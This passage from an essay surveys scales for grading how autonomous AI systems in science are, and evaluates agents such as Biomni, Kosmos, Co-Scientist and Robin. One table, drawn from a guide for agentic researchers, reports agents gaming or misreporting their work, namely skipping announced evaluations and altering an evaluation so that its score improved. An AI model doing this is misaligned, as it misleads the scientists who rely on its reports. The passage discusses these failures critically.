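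At level 3 the system forms hypotheses and plans experiments to test them, but people decide what form a hypothesis can take. At level 4 the system can choose the form too. Takahashi's example is the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was not moving as predicted, and no adjustment to the known planets would explain it, so astronomers added an unknown planet to the model. Adam could not extend its model in this way, so it could not correct its mistake about the glutaminase gene.

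Level 5 corresponds to the top of the driving scale, because people give only the purpose of the research and the system works out a plan. At level 6, the system also chooses the purpose. Takahashi expects a problem at level 4. A system doing experimental science would build up concepts through its own robots and sensors, and these concepts might not match human ones. A scientist who took over from the system might then be unable to follow what it had been doing, whereas a driver who takes back the wheel sees the same road as the car did.

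The last scale is for mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, present Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, and propose grading each result on two separate axes:

| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| H: primarily human, with minor help from AI | 0: negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or student exercise |
| C: people and AI both contribute something essential | 1: new, but below the standard of a research paper |
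| A: AI produces the core content without essential human intervention | 2: publishable in a reputable journal |
| | 3: a major advance, of the kind found in the top five general journals |
| | 4: a landmark of generational importance |

They grade their own results from A0, for some simple answers to old questions, to A2, for a paper in arithmetic geometry. In March 2026, before OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture in geometry, they knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. They also warn against reading too much into a level 2 grade, since that level covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones.

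Feng and colleagues grade a result H if an exchange with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution itself. This is consistent with treating a muse as less than a collaborator. But their grades place collaboration halfway between human and autonomous work, so a system that produces a proof alone gets an A even if it can't discuss the proof with anyone. The other scales don't measure how well a system works with people either.

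### Two systems on every scale

The grades for AlphaFold and Adam depend heavily on the scale used. The table below adds two more scales. Le Houx's runs from manual operation (0) to full autonomy (5). The scale in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs from computational oracle (1) through research assistant (2) and autonomous partner (3) to a future "generative architect" (4). The grades follow from the published definitions, and some are debatable.

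| Scale | What separates the levels | AlphaFold | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | How much people intervene | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tool, analyst, scientist | Whether the system forms hypotheses and new lines of inquiry | Tool | Between analyst and scientist |
| *AutoResearch AI* | Who controls and validates the work | L1 of 4 | L2 of 4 |
| Takahashi | What people must supply | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Feng and colleagues, applied to biology | Who produced the core content, and how much it matters | Usually H; significance varies by paper | A1 or A2 |
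| Le Houx | Who controls the experiment | Not applicable | 5 of 5 |
| Wei and colleagues | How much of the research cycle the system runs | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AlphaFold ranks at or near the bottom of every scale. The scales differ on whether performing one difficult task counts as a little autonomy or none. Takahashi would probably say none, since a computer that sorts images into categories is still carrying out an instruction, however sophisticated the calculation. On King's scale, a single bounded task is enough for level 1.

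The mathematics scale is awkward to apply to AlphaFold because its grades are for results rather than systems. If a biologist uses a predicted structure as one clue in explaining a disease, the paper gets an H. If the result is the predicted structure itself, the grade should be A, because AlphaFold produced all of it.

Adam's grades vary much more, from the middle of some scales to the top of another. It chose its hypotheses, ran the tests and interpreted the measurements, which is nearly everything Le Houx's top level requires. The same behaviour is level 3 on King's scale, two levels below the top, because people had set the question and the range of possible experiments. Adam needed no approval to go from one experiment to the next, but it is only L2 on the AutoResearch scale because people judged whether its findings were correct and new. It gets an A on the mathematics scale because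 Feng and colleagues give that grade even when people pose the question.

Adam is the hardest system to place on the three-rung ladder. It formulated hypotheses, as a scientist does, but they all concerned the same kind of question, and it never proposed a new line of inquiry. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no system had yet made a genuinely novel discovery and validated it experimentally from end to end. King, however, describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. They can disagree about Adam's work on yeast genes because people checked the enzymes by hand, which can be seen as either completing the discovery or only confirming it.

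Newer systems raise the same difficulty. *AutoResearch AI* places AI co-scientist, a Google system in which several agents propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, at L2, where it counts as work that people have to verify. Wei and colleagues put it at level 3 of 4, under the heading "full agentic discovery". Takahashi (2026) put it at level 4 of 6, the level for hypotheses in any form, in the talk *AIロボット駆動科学とAGI* ("AI- and Robot-Driven Science and AGI"). The robotic materials laboratory A-Lab is at the top of Le Houx's scale, but King classes it as a self-driving laboratory, which corresponds to level 3. Someone who read only the numbers could mistake a difference between scales for an advance of two levels in the field.

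A level means little without the name of the scale and the reason a system was assigned to it. King's scale seems the most useful for comparing whole systems, because it separates choosing an experiment from choosing a question. The AutoResearch boundary between L2 and L3 is a useful addition, because a system can run without interruption and still leave most of the checking to people.

### Autonomy is not merit

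King argues that autonomy should be reported separately from six other things:

- capability, or how well the system performs;
- generality, or the range of fields and kinds of problem it can handle;
- scale, or how many hypotheses, agents, experiments and laboratories it coordinates;
- reliability, or how often it makes mistakes and how bad they are;
- significance, or how important its discoveries are;
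- risk, or what could happen if it fails or somebody misuses it.

A closed-loop system might make a more important discovery than one with open-ended autonomy, whose work might be trivial or wrong. AlphaFold has almost no autonomy, but it has mattered far more to biology than Adam.

Takahashi gives a stranger example, in which biologists build an artificial cell with a simple genetic circuit for processing symbols, and the cell learns by trial and error to represent its surroundings in order to survive. The cell would have reached level 6 in a broad sense, because nobody gave it its purposes, but it would still be a very poor scientist.

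Low autonomy can also be a choice, so a system's level is not a measure of its quality. King points out that people may closely supervise a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons. At a shared X-ray or neutron source, visiting researchers typically get 48 to 96 hours with the equipment, and a mistake can destroy a unique sample or damage the instrument. Le Houx therefore considers the top level an unacceptable risk there and recommends aiming for levels 3 and 4. At level 4, the system plans a series of experiments, but a person can veto any major change.

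Giving a system one grade is also a problem because its autonomy may vary within a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by a team at Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team used AI agents to help train a language model. The agents cleaned data, launched training runs, diagnosed failures and sped up training by adjusting how data moved from storage. Nine of the main contributors then rated the agents' autonomy on 11 types of task, using the team's own five-level scale.

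At L2 on this scale, the AI follows procedures that people have specified. At L3 it manages routine work but needs approval for important decisions, and at L4 it plans and carries out work independently toward an objective that people have set. L5 would require it to find the objectives as well. After discussing the ratings, the team assigned these levels:

| Type of task | Level |
|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring; deployment | L4 |
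| Seven other types of task | L3 |
| Designing the model's architecture; designing the learning algorithm | L2 |

Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5, and nobody rated either design task above L3. The raters were assessing their own project, and the team warns against reading anything into small differences between averages. But the gap between running experiments and designing the model is not small, and a single grade would hide it. An overall L3 would be a fair average of the tasks, but it would be misleading about the research because the agents had the least autonomy in the decisions that most affect what kind of model it is.

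It would be better to grade each part of the research separately: choosing the question, forming the hypothesis, designing the test, running it, interpreting the result and checking it. Adam would then score well on running tests and badly on choosing questions, and nobody would have to combine the two scores into one.

### What evidence does a grade need?

King would assign a level based on what people were observed to do during the research, not on how the makers describe the system. This requires a provenance record, a log of which person or system selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, dealt with failures, chose the analysis, interpreted the result and formulated the claim. Feng and colleagues publish short "interaction cards" for this purpose.

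King wants human interventions classified by scientific importance as well as counted, because some matter far more than others. Replacing a hundred reagent bottles might not affect a system's claim to a discovery, but a single sentence from a scientist could if it supplied the decisive idea. King doesn't rate a system as highly autonomous if experts have quietly repaired its reasoning.

Weighting the interventions takes judgement, and people who want the system to look impressive may judge poorly. It also matters when the record begins. A log that started with Adam's first experiment would show little human intervention in its reasoning, but it would leave out people's largest contribution, which was writing the model of yeast that determined which hypotheses Adam could form.

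The test also has to be fair. BACON recovered Kepler's law from figures its makers had prepared, and a modern language model's training data may have included the answer. King accepts that rediscovery can show competence, but not that it shows creativity. A stronger test limits the system to what people knew before a certain date and checks whether it can anticipate later discoveries, although hints of the answer may still get through.

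King's strongest test uses a problem that nobody has solved. Before anyone knows the result, the testers fix and record the question, the information available to the system, its configuration and what people will contribute. Independent experiment, observation or formal proof must then confirm the result; approval from another language model doesn't count. Fixing the question in advance prevents people from giving a system a hundred problems and publishing the one success as if they had planned to test only that problem.

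Even a problem listed as unsolved needs checking. Feng and colleagues took problems from a database of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and one turned out to be nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 exam used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They left it out of their graded results. King would search papers, preprints, patents, databases and the model's own sources of information before calling anything new.

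A well-designed test of capability may provide very little evidence about autonomy. CASP, a long-running assessment of protein-structure prediction, uses structures that have not yet been released, so programs can't look up the answers. A high score is therefore good evidence that a program such as AlphaFold works. But the organisers choose the proteins and define success, so even a perfect score would not move AlphaFold up King's scale.

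### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The most ambitious target for these systems is the Nobel Turing Challenge. Hiroaki Kitano proposed it at a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in February 2020. The goal, as Takahashi reports it, is to develop by 2050 an autonomous AI system that makes Nobel-quality discoveries at least as well as human scientists do. King lists nine criteria for judging whether a system has succeeded:

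| Criterion | What has to be established | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The claim is true or well supported | Independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Novelty | Nobody already had the main idea | A thorough search of earlier work, and a record made in advance |
| Autonomy | Which scientific decisions the system made | A complete log of decisions and interventions |
| Generality | The ability carries over to other problems | Results in new fields, with new instruments and tasks |
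| Efficiency | How much reliable knowledge the resources produced | Comparison of the whole process with people and other algorithms |
| Reproducibility | Others can reach the same conclusion | Replication at other sites and with other methods |
| Explanation | People understand more as a result | A controlled study of what people can do afterwards |
| Safety | The system stayed within justified limits | Adversarial tests, audits and a record of incidents |
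| Significance | How important the result is | Independent experts, and its effect on later science |

The system has to make a new and important discovery, but it does not have to receive a Nobel Prize. It has to contribute the decisive idea rather than retrieve it, and work at a high and clearly documented level of autonomy. It also has to report the discovery and its limitations, and the discovery has to survive independent checking. King also wants the achievement to be repeatable on more than one problem.

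A prize would not prove that an AI system had met the challenge. AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but people chose the problem and decided how to approach it, so AlphaFold does not meet the challenge. Adam comes much closer on autonomy but falls far short on significance and generality.

King doesn't say which level counts as "high". If closed-loop autonomy is enough, a self-driving laboratory could qualify by finding an extraordinary material within a search that people had designed. If the system has to find the important problem itself, only open-ended autonomy would qualify. The second reading is closer to what people usually mean by an AI that deserves a Nobel Prize, but the challenge would be easier to judge if its organisers chose one before anyone claimed to have won.

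## What must a system do to count as an assistant?

To turn a scientist's goal into a result, an assistant must break the goal into steps, choose software for them, notice when a step has failed, recover, and report accurately what it did.

One run of Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, illustrates these requirements. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a scientist who wanted to use data from 336,162 embryonic cell nuclei to learn which genes control others as the human skeleton forms. Given detailed instructions, Biomni divided the work into ten stages and chose established programs for stages such as inferring which genes regulate which. When its code failed, for instance because variable names didn't match, it debugged the code on a sample of the data and continued. It finished in just over five hours and left its code, figures, logs and a report for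 the scientist to inspect.

The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* points out that real analysis requires choosing methods, debugging, checking assumptions and recognising uncertainty, as well as knowing a lot of biology. It cites a test with 205 questions from realistic analyses, on which two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only about 15% to 21%.

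Accurate reporting may be the most important requirement, though it is easy to overlook. When an agent fails, the scientist loses some time, but if the agent reports the failure as a success, a false result can end up in a paper.

### Reliability over many steps

An agent can be good at every step of a task and still usually fail at the whole. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. If nobody repairs any errors, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

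| Steps | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | less than 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Biomni averaged between 6 and 24 steps on the types of task Huang and colleagues tested. When a task takes many steps, a small improvement in accuracy at each step can make a useless assistant useful. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step almost always fails a 50-step task, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds more often than not.

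Checking helps even more. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent can retry a rejected step once. If p is 0.95, each step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.993. Over 50 steps, the chance of success rises from 0.08 to 0.70. Unlimited retries would raise it only to 0.77, because the check would still miss some errors. A check that caught every error would help more, raising it to 0.88 with a single retry.

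*A Research Agent for All Biology* describes a check of this kind in Biomni, where a judge makes the agent repeat a step if its work fell short. But the calculation assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, which is often unrealistic. An agent that has misinterpreted the data will probably do so again, and a judge based on a similar language model may make the same mistake.

### When a score finds the errors

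Errors are easiest to catch when they lower a score. Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system, writes scientific software to maximise a score chosen by scientists. *The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) treats the 2026 Nature papers on ERA and two other AI systems as landmarks.

In ERA, the system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it. ERA then picks a program for the model to rewrite, favouring those with high scores but giving a bonus to those it has explored least. It keeps every earlier program, so it can go back when a series of changes stops helping. A bad rewrite wastes some computing time but does no other harm, so errors don't accumulate as they do in the table.

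One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. The software has to remove differences caused by the laboratories' methods while keeping the biological ones. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and the group tested them on six others totaling about 1.7 million cells. Of the 87 methods tested, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method, partly because it combined two existing methods, using one to correct the data before applying the other.

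ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States for the 2024–25 season. Its average error score was 26, against 29 for the combined forecast of the expert teams that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. For each forecast, ERA chose its model using the preceding six weeks of data. This is a fair design, but the group ran the test retrospectively, which is less demanding than forecasting live.

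Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with having a language model write many programs independently and keeping the best. Across five models and two tasks, ERA's search through 128 programs beat the best of 1,000 independent attempts in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was GPT-5 on the single-cell task, where its independent attempts were already very good.

People chose the problems, the data and the scores, and many of ERA's best programs started from methods people had published. Aygün and colleagues distinguish writing better predictive software from genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes.

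### When a mistake looks like a result

Most research has no such score. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad objective from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. It runs up to ten analyses and literature searches at a time, records summaries in a shared "world model", and uses this record to choose the next tasks (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Because many tasks run in parallel, one failed analysis need not ruin the rest.

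To measure its accuracy, the group asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

Each finding in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at this rate about five of them would be wrong. Interpretations were wrong most often, and the group thinks this is probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also found that it made claims that were too strong. The current version may be better. Its developers report several improvements in *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) and say that multiple drug companies now use it.

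In *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* ("How AI Takes Part in Research Is Changing Profoundly"), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Zhang (2026) reports that a molecular geneticist at Stanford gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. Making more accurate statements would not necessarily have helped Kosmos avoid this mistake. After the scientist corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before.

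This anecdote comes from a news report, but it illustrates a kind of error that automatic checks easily miss. Code that ignores a column still runs, and every number it produces may be correct for the analysis it performs. To catch the error, someone has to know what the column means and why it matters. In the 2025 version, scientists could not intervene during a run, so a misunderstanding at the start could affect hours of work.

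Biomni is another example, though Huang and colleagues present it as a success. A researcher gave it 458 files of glucose and body-temperature readings from wearable sensors on 30 people, and asked whether they contained meaningful patterns in body heat. Biomni inferred mealtimes from rises in glucose, compared temperatures before and after, and reported a consistent response to eating. The average rise was 2.19 °C, and individual results ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 15.56 °C.

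No meal raises a person's body temperature by 15 °C, so some of the readings must have another cause, perhaps a sensor that slipped or touched the skin only part of the time. Even the average rise would give most people a fever. The data may still contain a real effect, but a scientist would have to deal with these readings before believing it.

### A protocol that a laboratory can test

A design for an experiment is easier to judge, because somebody can carry it out. In a July 2026 test that Zhang describes, researchers asked Biomni to design a gene-editing experiment that would insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a circular DNA molecule that biologists use to carry genetic information into cells. Biomni chose the sequence, designed the assembly of the fragments, planned how to grow the bacteria, and explained how to check whether the insertion had worked. Although Yuanhao Qu, a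 co-founder of Phylo, which now develops Biomni, said it had completed the whole process, Biomni did not do the laboratory work.

Huang and colleagues had already reported the outcome of a very similar task. A scientist wanted a common plasmid to carry the instructions for a guide RNA, which directs a gene-editing enzyme to its target. Biomni found where to insert them, designed three guides for the human gene B2M, and wrote a protocol. It also designed a primer, a short piece of DNA needed to sequence the result. The scientist followed the protocol exactly. Bacterial colonies appeared the next day, and the two the scientist sequenced both had the correct insertion.

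Two colonies from one routine procedure are limited evidence. The group also gave ten realistic tasks of this type to Biomni, the language model Claude 3.7 without Biomni's tools, a trainee with a master's degree, and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each protocol rated Biomni's equal to the postdoctoral researcher's in accuracy and completeness. The trainee's were often incomplete. With only one person at each level, the comparison can't show how Biomni would do against trainees or experts in general.

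King is more sceptical, and told Zhang's newspaper that AI-written protocols often look complete but are unreliable. King compares them to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. Both views could be right, because inserting DNA into a plasmid is a standard procedure, while many other experiments are not.

### Working from a written plan

Researchers can also reduce errors by changing how they use an agent. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, describes a workflow for mathematics and machine learning that lets an agent work for hours or days between reviews.

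The researcher provides a question, the necessary software and data, and any earlier work, including approaches that failed. The agent asks about anything unclear, then writes a plan for the researcher to approve or refine. It then repeatedly explores, plans an experiment, runs and analyses it, and records the result. It keeps a report and a list of unfinished tasks, and rereads both at the start of every session because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researcher reads the report from time to time and adjusts the plan.

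The group gives its agents ten rules, each a response to something that had gone wrong. Five of them show how many ways an agent can fail at being an assistant:

| What the agent did | Rule |
|---|---|
| Announced a full evaluation, then skipped parts of it | Do what you say you will do |
| Ran out of memory and concluded that the method couldn't handle large problems | Fix a crash before abandoning an idea |
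| Made two changes at once, so nobody could tell which had helped | Change one thing per experiment |
| Tested on a different number of samples "to speed up evaluation", which improved its score | Never alter the evaluation |
| Derived a formula that was wrong by a factor of two but gave plausible results | Try to disprove a claim before making it |

The rules are only instructions, and an agent may break them. The group therefore also recommends automatic checks, such as tests that run whenever the agent edits a file.

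In its longest session, an agent worked for more than 20 hours without human intervention on an algorithm for training language models. It ran over 40 experiments and found two changes that together improved the model's predictions by about 5% on a standard measure. The improvement held when the group repeated the training with different random starting points, but they had tested it on only one model design and one dataset, and they could not guarantee that the combination of changes was new.

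Zimmer and colleagues call an agent a "collaborator" when the researcher assigns each task in turn, and a "research associate" when it works from a plan. By the definitions used here, both are normally assistants, because the researcher sets the direction. The boundary is not always clear, though. For example, one agent was supposed to repair a method for making language models smaller, but it showed that the method was mathematically flawed and found a different, more effective technique in the process.

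### Does checking cost less than doing?

At this stage the scientist still chooses the question, prepares the data, defines success, and judges whether the result is right, new and worth publishing. Kosmos gave its best insights when people had labelled and formatted the data well, and its direction depended on how they worded the objective. Kexin Huang, who led the work on Biomni, says in Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) that choosing what to pursue will always require human experience and reasoning. That is a strong prediction, which current systems can neither confirm nor rule out.

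An assistant is worth having only if the work it leaves to the scientist takes less time than doing the whole task alone. Suppose the task would take the scientist D hours, briefing the assistant and checking its work takes C hours, and the work is usable with probability q. If the scientist has to do the whole task whenever the work is unusable, the assistant saves time on average when C + (1 − q)D < D, which simplifies to C < qD. For a 60-hour task and an assistant that succeeds 80% of the time, briefing and checking must take less than 48 hours.

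That is hard in practice because most published figures give only D. Biomni completed a sensor analysis in 40 minutes, and Jure Leskovec, its senior author, estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more for what appears to be the same analysis. The 40 minutes don't include the time needed to find out why one person's recorded temperature rose by 15 °C.

Mitchener and colleagues calculate that a Kosmos run does 4.1 months of work, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis. Academic groups who used it estimated 6.14 months on average. Neither figure subtracts the time needed for checking, which Mitchener and colleagues call "time-intensive". A report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in all. If each claim took two hours to check, checking them all would take roughly 150 to 200 hours, or about a month of work.

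On these assumptions, checking the work takes about a quarter as much effort as doing it. But a good scientist might have reached the same findings without reading 1,500 papers, which would make the saving smaller. Checking every claim would not reveal an overlooked column, because no claim in the report would mention it.

The evidence is much stronger where a computer can do the checking. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that verifying a candidate takes almost no resources in mathematics and in searches for better programs, while tests in biomedicine are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Some biomedical analyses fall in between. OpenScientist (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*) built a model that successfully predicted survival from blood proteins in a group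 of patients whose data had been withheld. Checking a prediction against existing data takes few resources, but it doesn't show why the prediction works.

Stanford University says more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype of Biomni, so many scientists evidently find it worth their time, but this doesn't show how many errors they miss. Scripps AI Enablement reports that a newer test, BiomniBench, examines the process an agent follows on types of task taken from 32,014 requests by Biomni's users. This could reveal which steps go wrong. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to time one group of scientists doing a set of tasks and another group checking an agent's attempts at them, then count the mistakes each group let through.

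## What must an assistant do to count as a collaborator?

An assistant counts as a collaborator if it supplies an idea essential to the result and its exchange with people changes what both sides do next. It doesn't qualify if the people would probably have reached the result without it, or if it hands over an answer and takes no further part.

A system can improve a paper without meeting the first condition. In one project that Feng and colleagues describe, computer scientists needed a fact from number theory to show that an algorithm was fast. The mathematician Carlo Pagano proved a version that was good enough. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, later proved a sharper one, which went into the published paper. Feng and colleagues still grade the paper as primarily human because Aletheia's contribution was small and the people could have made it themselves.

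### How Co-Scientist develops a hypothesis

Google designed Co-Scientist to supply ideas across the sciences, but has tested it mainly in biology and medicine. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents, all built on the language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, papers or ideas at any time. A supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan and divides the work:

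1. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. A reflection agent reviews them. It discards obviously flawed ones quickly, then searches the literature to check the rest. It can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each separately. If one is false, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. The leading ones face each other in debates of several rounds, and weaker ones get a single comparison.
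4. An evolution agent tries to improve the winners by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning.
5. A meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, then gains points when it wins a comparison and drops points when it loses. In the standard formula, a hypothesis rated A should beat one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. Because a language model judges the comparisons, a high rating shows only that the model judged a hypothesis better than its rivals.

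Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as Co-Scientist spent more time computing. The evidence from human judges is weaker. Experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 goals they had written themselves. Co-Scientist had the best average, 2.36, but four systems of equal quality would each average 2.5. The experts rated its outputs 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for likely impact. Gottweis and colleagues say that evaluations this small can't support reliable conclusions.

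### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments provide better evidence than ratings. Most of the tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and used cancer cells grown in the laboratory.

| What Co-Scientist proposed | Who narrowed the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New uses for existing drugs against leukaemia | Oncologists chose 5 from the top 30 | 3 of 5 inhibited the cancer cells |
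| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against leukaemia | Experts chose 3 | 1 of 3 did |
| Combinations of two or three leukaemia drugs | Not stated | 7 tested: mostly stronger together in one type of cell, mixed results in another |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs that act on them | Experts chose 3 targets | 2 of 3 drugs reduced scarring |

The first row contains the most potent drug, binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma. In three of the four types of leukaemia cell, concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar halved the cells' viability, while non-cancerous cells needed far more. An earlier trial in leukaemia had found that binimetinib did little for patients who had already had many treatments, and Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

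The second row is a harder test of originality. The successful drug, KIRA6, halved the viability of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, against 180 for the non-cancerous cells, an encouraging 18-fold gap. But the same effect took 144 nanomolar in a second type, and 870 and 1,750 in the other two. The drug was therefore more toxic to the non-cancerous cells than to these last two types. Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel, because other researchers had already tried to treat leukaemia by targeting the same protein with different drugs.

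The liver result comes from a separate study. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that the researchers grew organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of human liver cells, and tested 25 drugs on them. One of the two successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment, which would make a clinical trial easier to start.

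Three of the five drugs tested in the leukaemia experiments succeeded, but the experiments did not show how many would have worked if the oncologists had picked five without Co-Scientist. The oncologists also used their own knowledge of the disease to choose from its list, so the successes are partly theirs. KIRA6 comes closest to meeting the first condition, since no earlier evidence pointed to that drug. There is less evidence that Co-Scientist meets the second condition. Scientists could comment on its ideas, but Gottweis and colleagues describe learning from experimental feedback as something for a future version.

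### The Imperial College test

José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these pieces, called cf-PICIs, build their own protein shell, much like the head of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. To enter a new cell, the shell needs a tail, which it takes from a phage. A phage's tail normally attaches to only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs are found in very different species.

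Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that the group had been thinking about this topic for over ten years. Their experiments had shown that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, and so can enter many different bacteria. They had not yet published this, and Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the reason was a patent application. The group gave Co-Scientist the research question, the introduction to their paper and its list of references. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed.

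Co-Scientist only produced the hypothesis, which took two days, while much of the group's ten years went on the experiments needed to show that it was right.

A more serious objection is that Co-Scientist had been given part of the answer. New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that the material it was given included a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described these pieces of DNA taking tails from phages. At the time, the group thought the pieces could use tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The group later found that they could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and says Co-Scientist put the bits together.

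Co-Scientist may still have done more than copy the answer. The papers didn't state the last step, and Penadés says that the other AI systems the group tried all failed, some even when given the paper that described the answer. Combining published findings can also be a contribution. Swanson did this when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, and King points out that hypotheses can go unnoticed in the literature because nobody can read all of it.

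But Swanson had to find the relevant papers among thousands, whereas Co-Scientist received a reading list from people who knew the answer, along with an introduction written to lead up to it. This probably made the problem much easier, even though neither document contained the solution. New Scientist also suggests that Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it missed an apparent limitation that had held those people back. If so, missing the limitation was useful, but less impressive than working out why it wasn't real.

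The case was a fairly good test of Co-Scientist, but it would not be an example of collaboration even if none of these objections held. The group already had the result, so Co-Scientist's idea can't have been essential to it. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper".

Co-Scientist also offered four other hypotheses. In an interview quoted by *ay ay ay ai*, a commentary on the case, Penadés said that all four made sense and that the group had never thought of one of them. The group has started work on that one. If it turns out to be right, it will be a much better example than the hypothesis that made the news.

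### Robin's cycle of proposals and data

FutureHouse's system Robin uses experimental results to decide what to propose next. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of several specialised agents. FutureHouse had already built the agents Crow and Falcon to search the literature and Finch to analyse data.

The team asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in which the centre of the retina deteriorates. Robin and the researchers then took turns:

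| Stage | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | Chose the disease |
| First hypothesis | Read the literature and proposed helping certain retinal cells to clear away more debris | |
| First experiments | Proposed the strategy and analysed the data | Did the laboratory work |
| Follow-up | Proposed measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks enzymes called ROCK | Treated the cells and made the measurements |
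| Interpretation | Found that a gene called ABCA1 had become more active | |
| Next candidates | Proposed two more drugs, ripasudil and KL001 | Tested them |

The ABCA1 gene carries the instructions for a protein that moves fats out of cells. Thakur treats the gene's increased activity as a clue to how the treatment might work, not as proof. The researchers later found the same increase in cells treated with ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Showing that ripasudil helps patients would still take further laboratory studies and then clinical trials.

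People chose the disease for Robin to work on and did all the laboratory work. The abstract of the Nature paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate than the "end-to-end" discovery described in FutureHouse's announcement. Robin is less automated in the laboratory than Adam, which ran its own experiments. But Adam was limited to one kind of hypothesis, while Robin can draw on the whole medical literature and change the kind of experiment as it goes.

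Robin comes closer than Co-Scientist to meeting both conditions. It supplied the treatment strategy and the candidate drugs, its proposals determined which experiments people ran, and the results affected its next proposals. But people mostly gave it data in return. The published accounts don't describe anyone arguing with Robin about whether clearing debris was the right strategy. The best examples of back-and-forth over an idea come from mathematics.

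### Two papers with essential contributions from both sides

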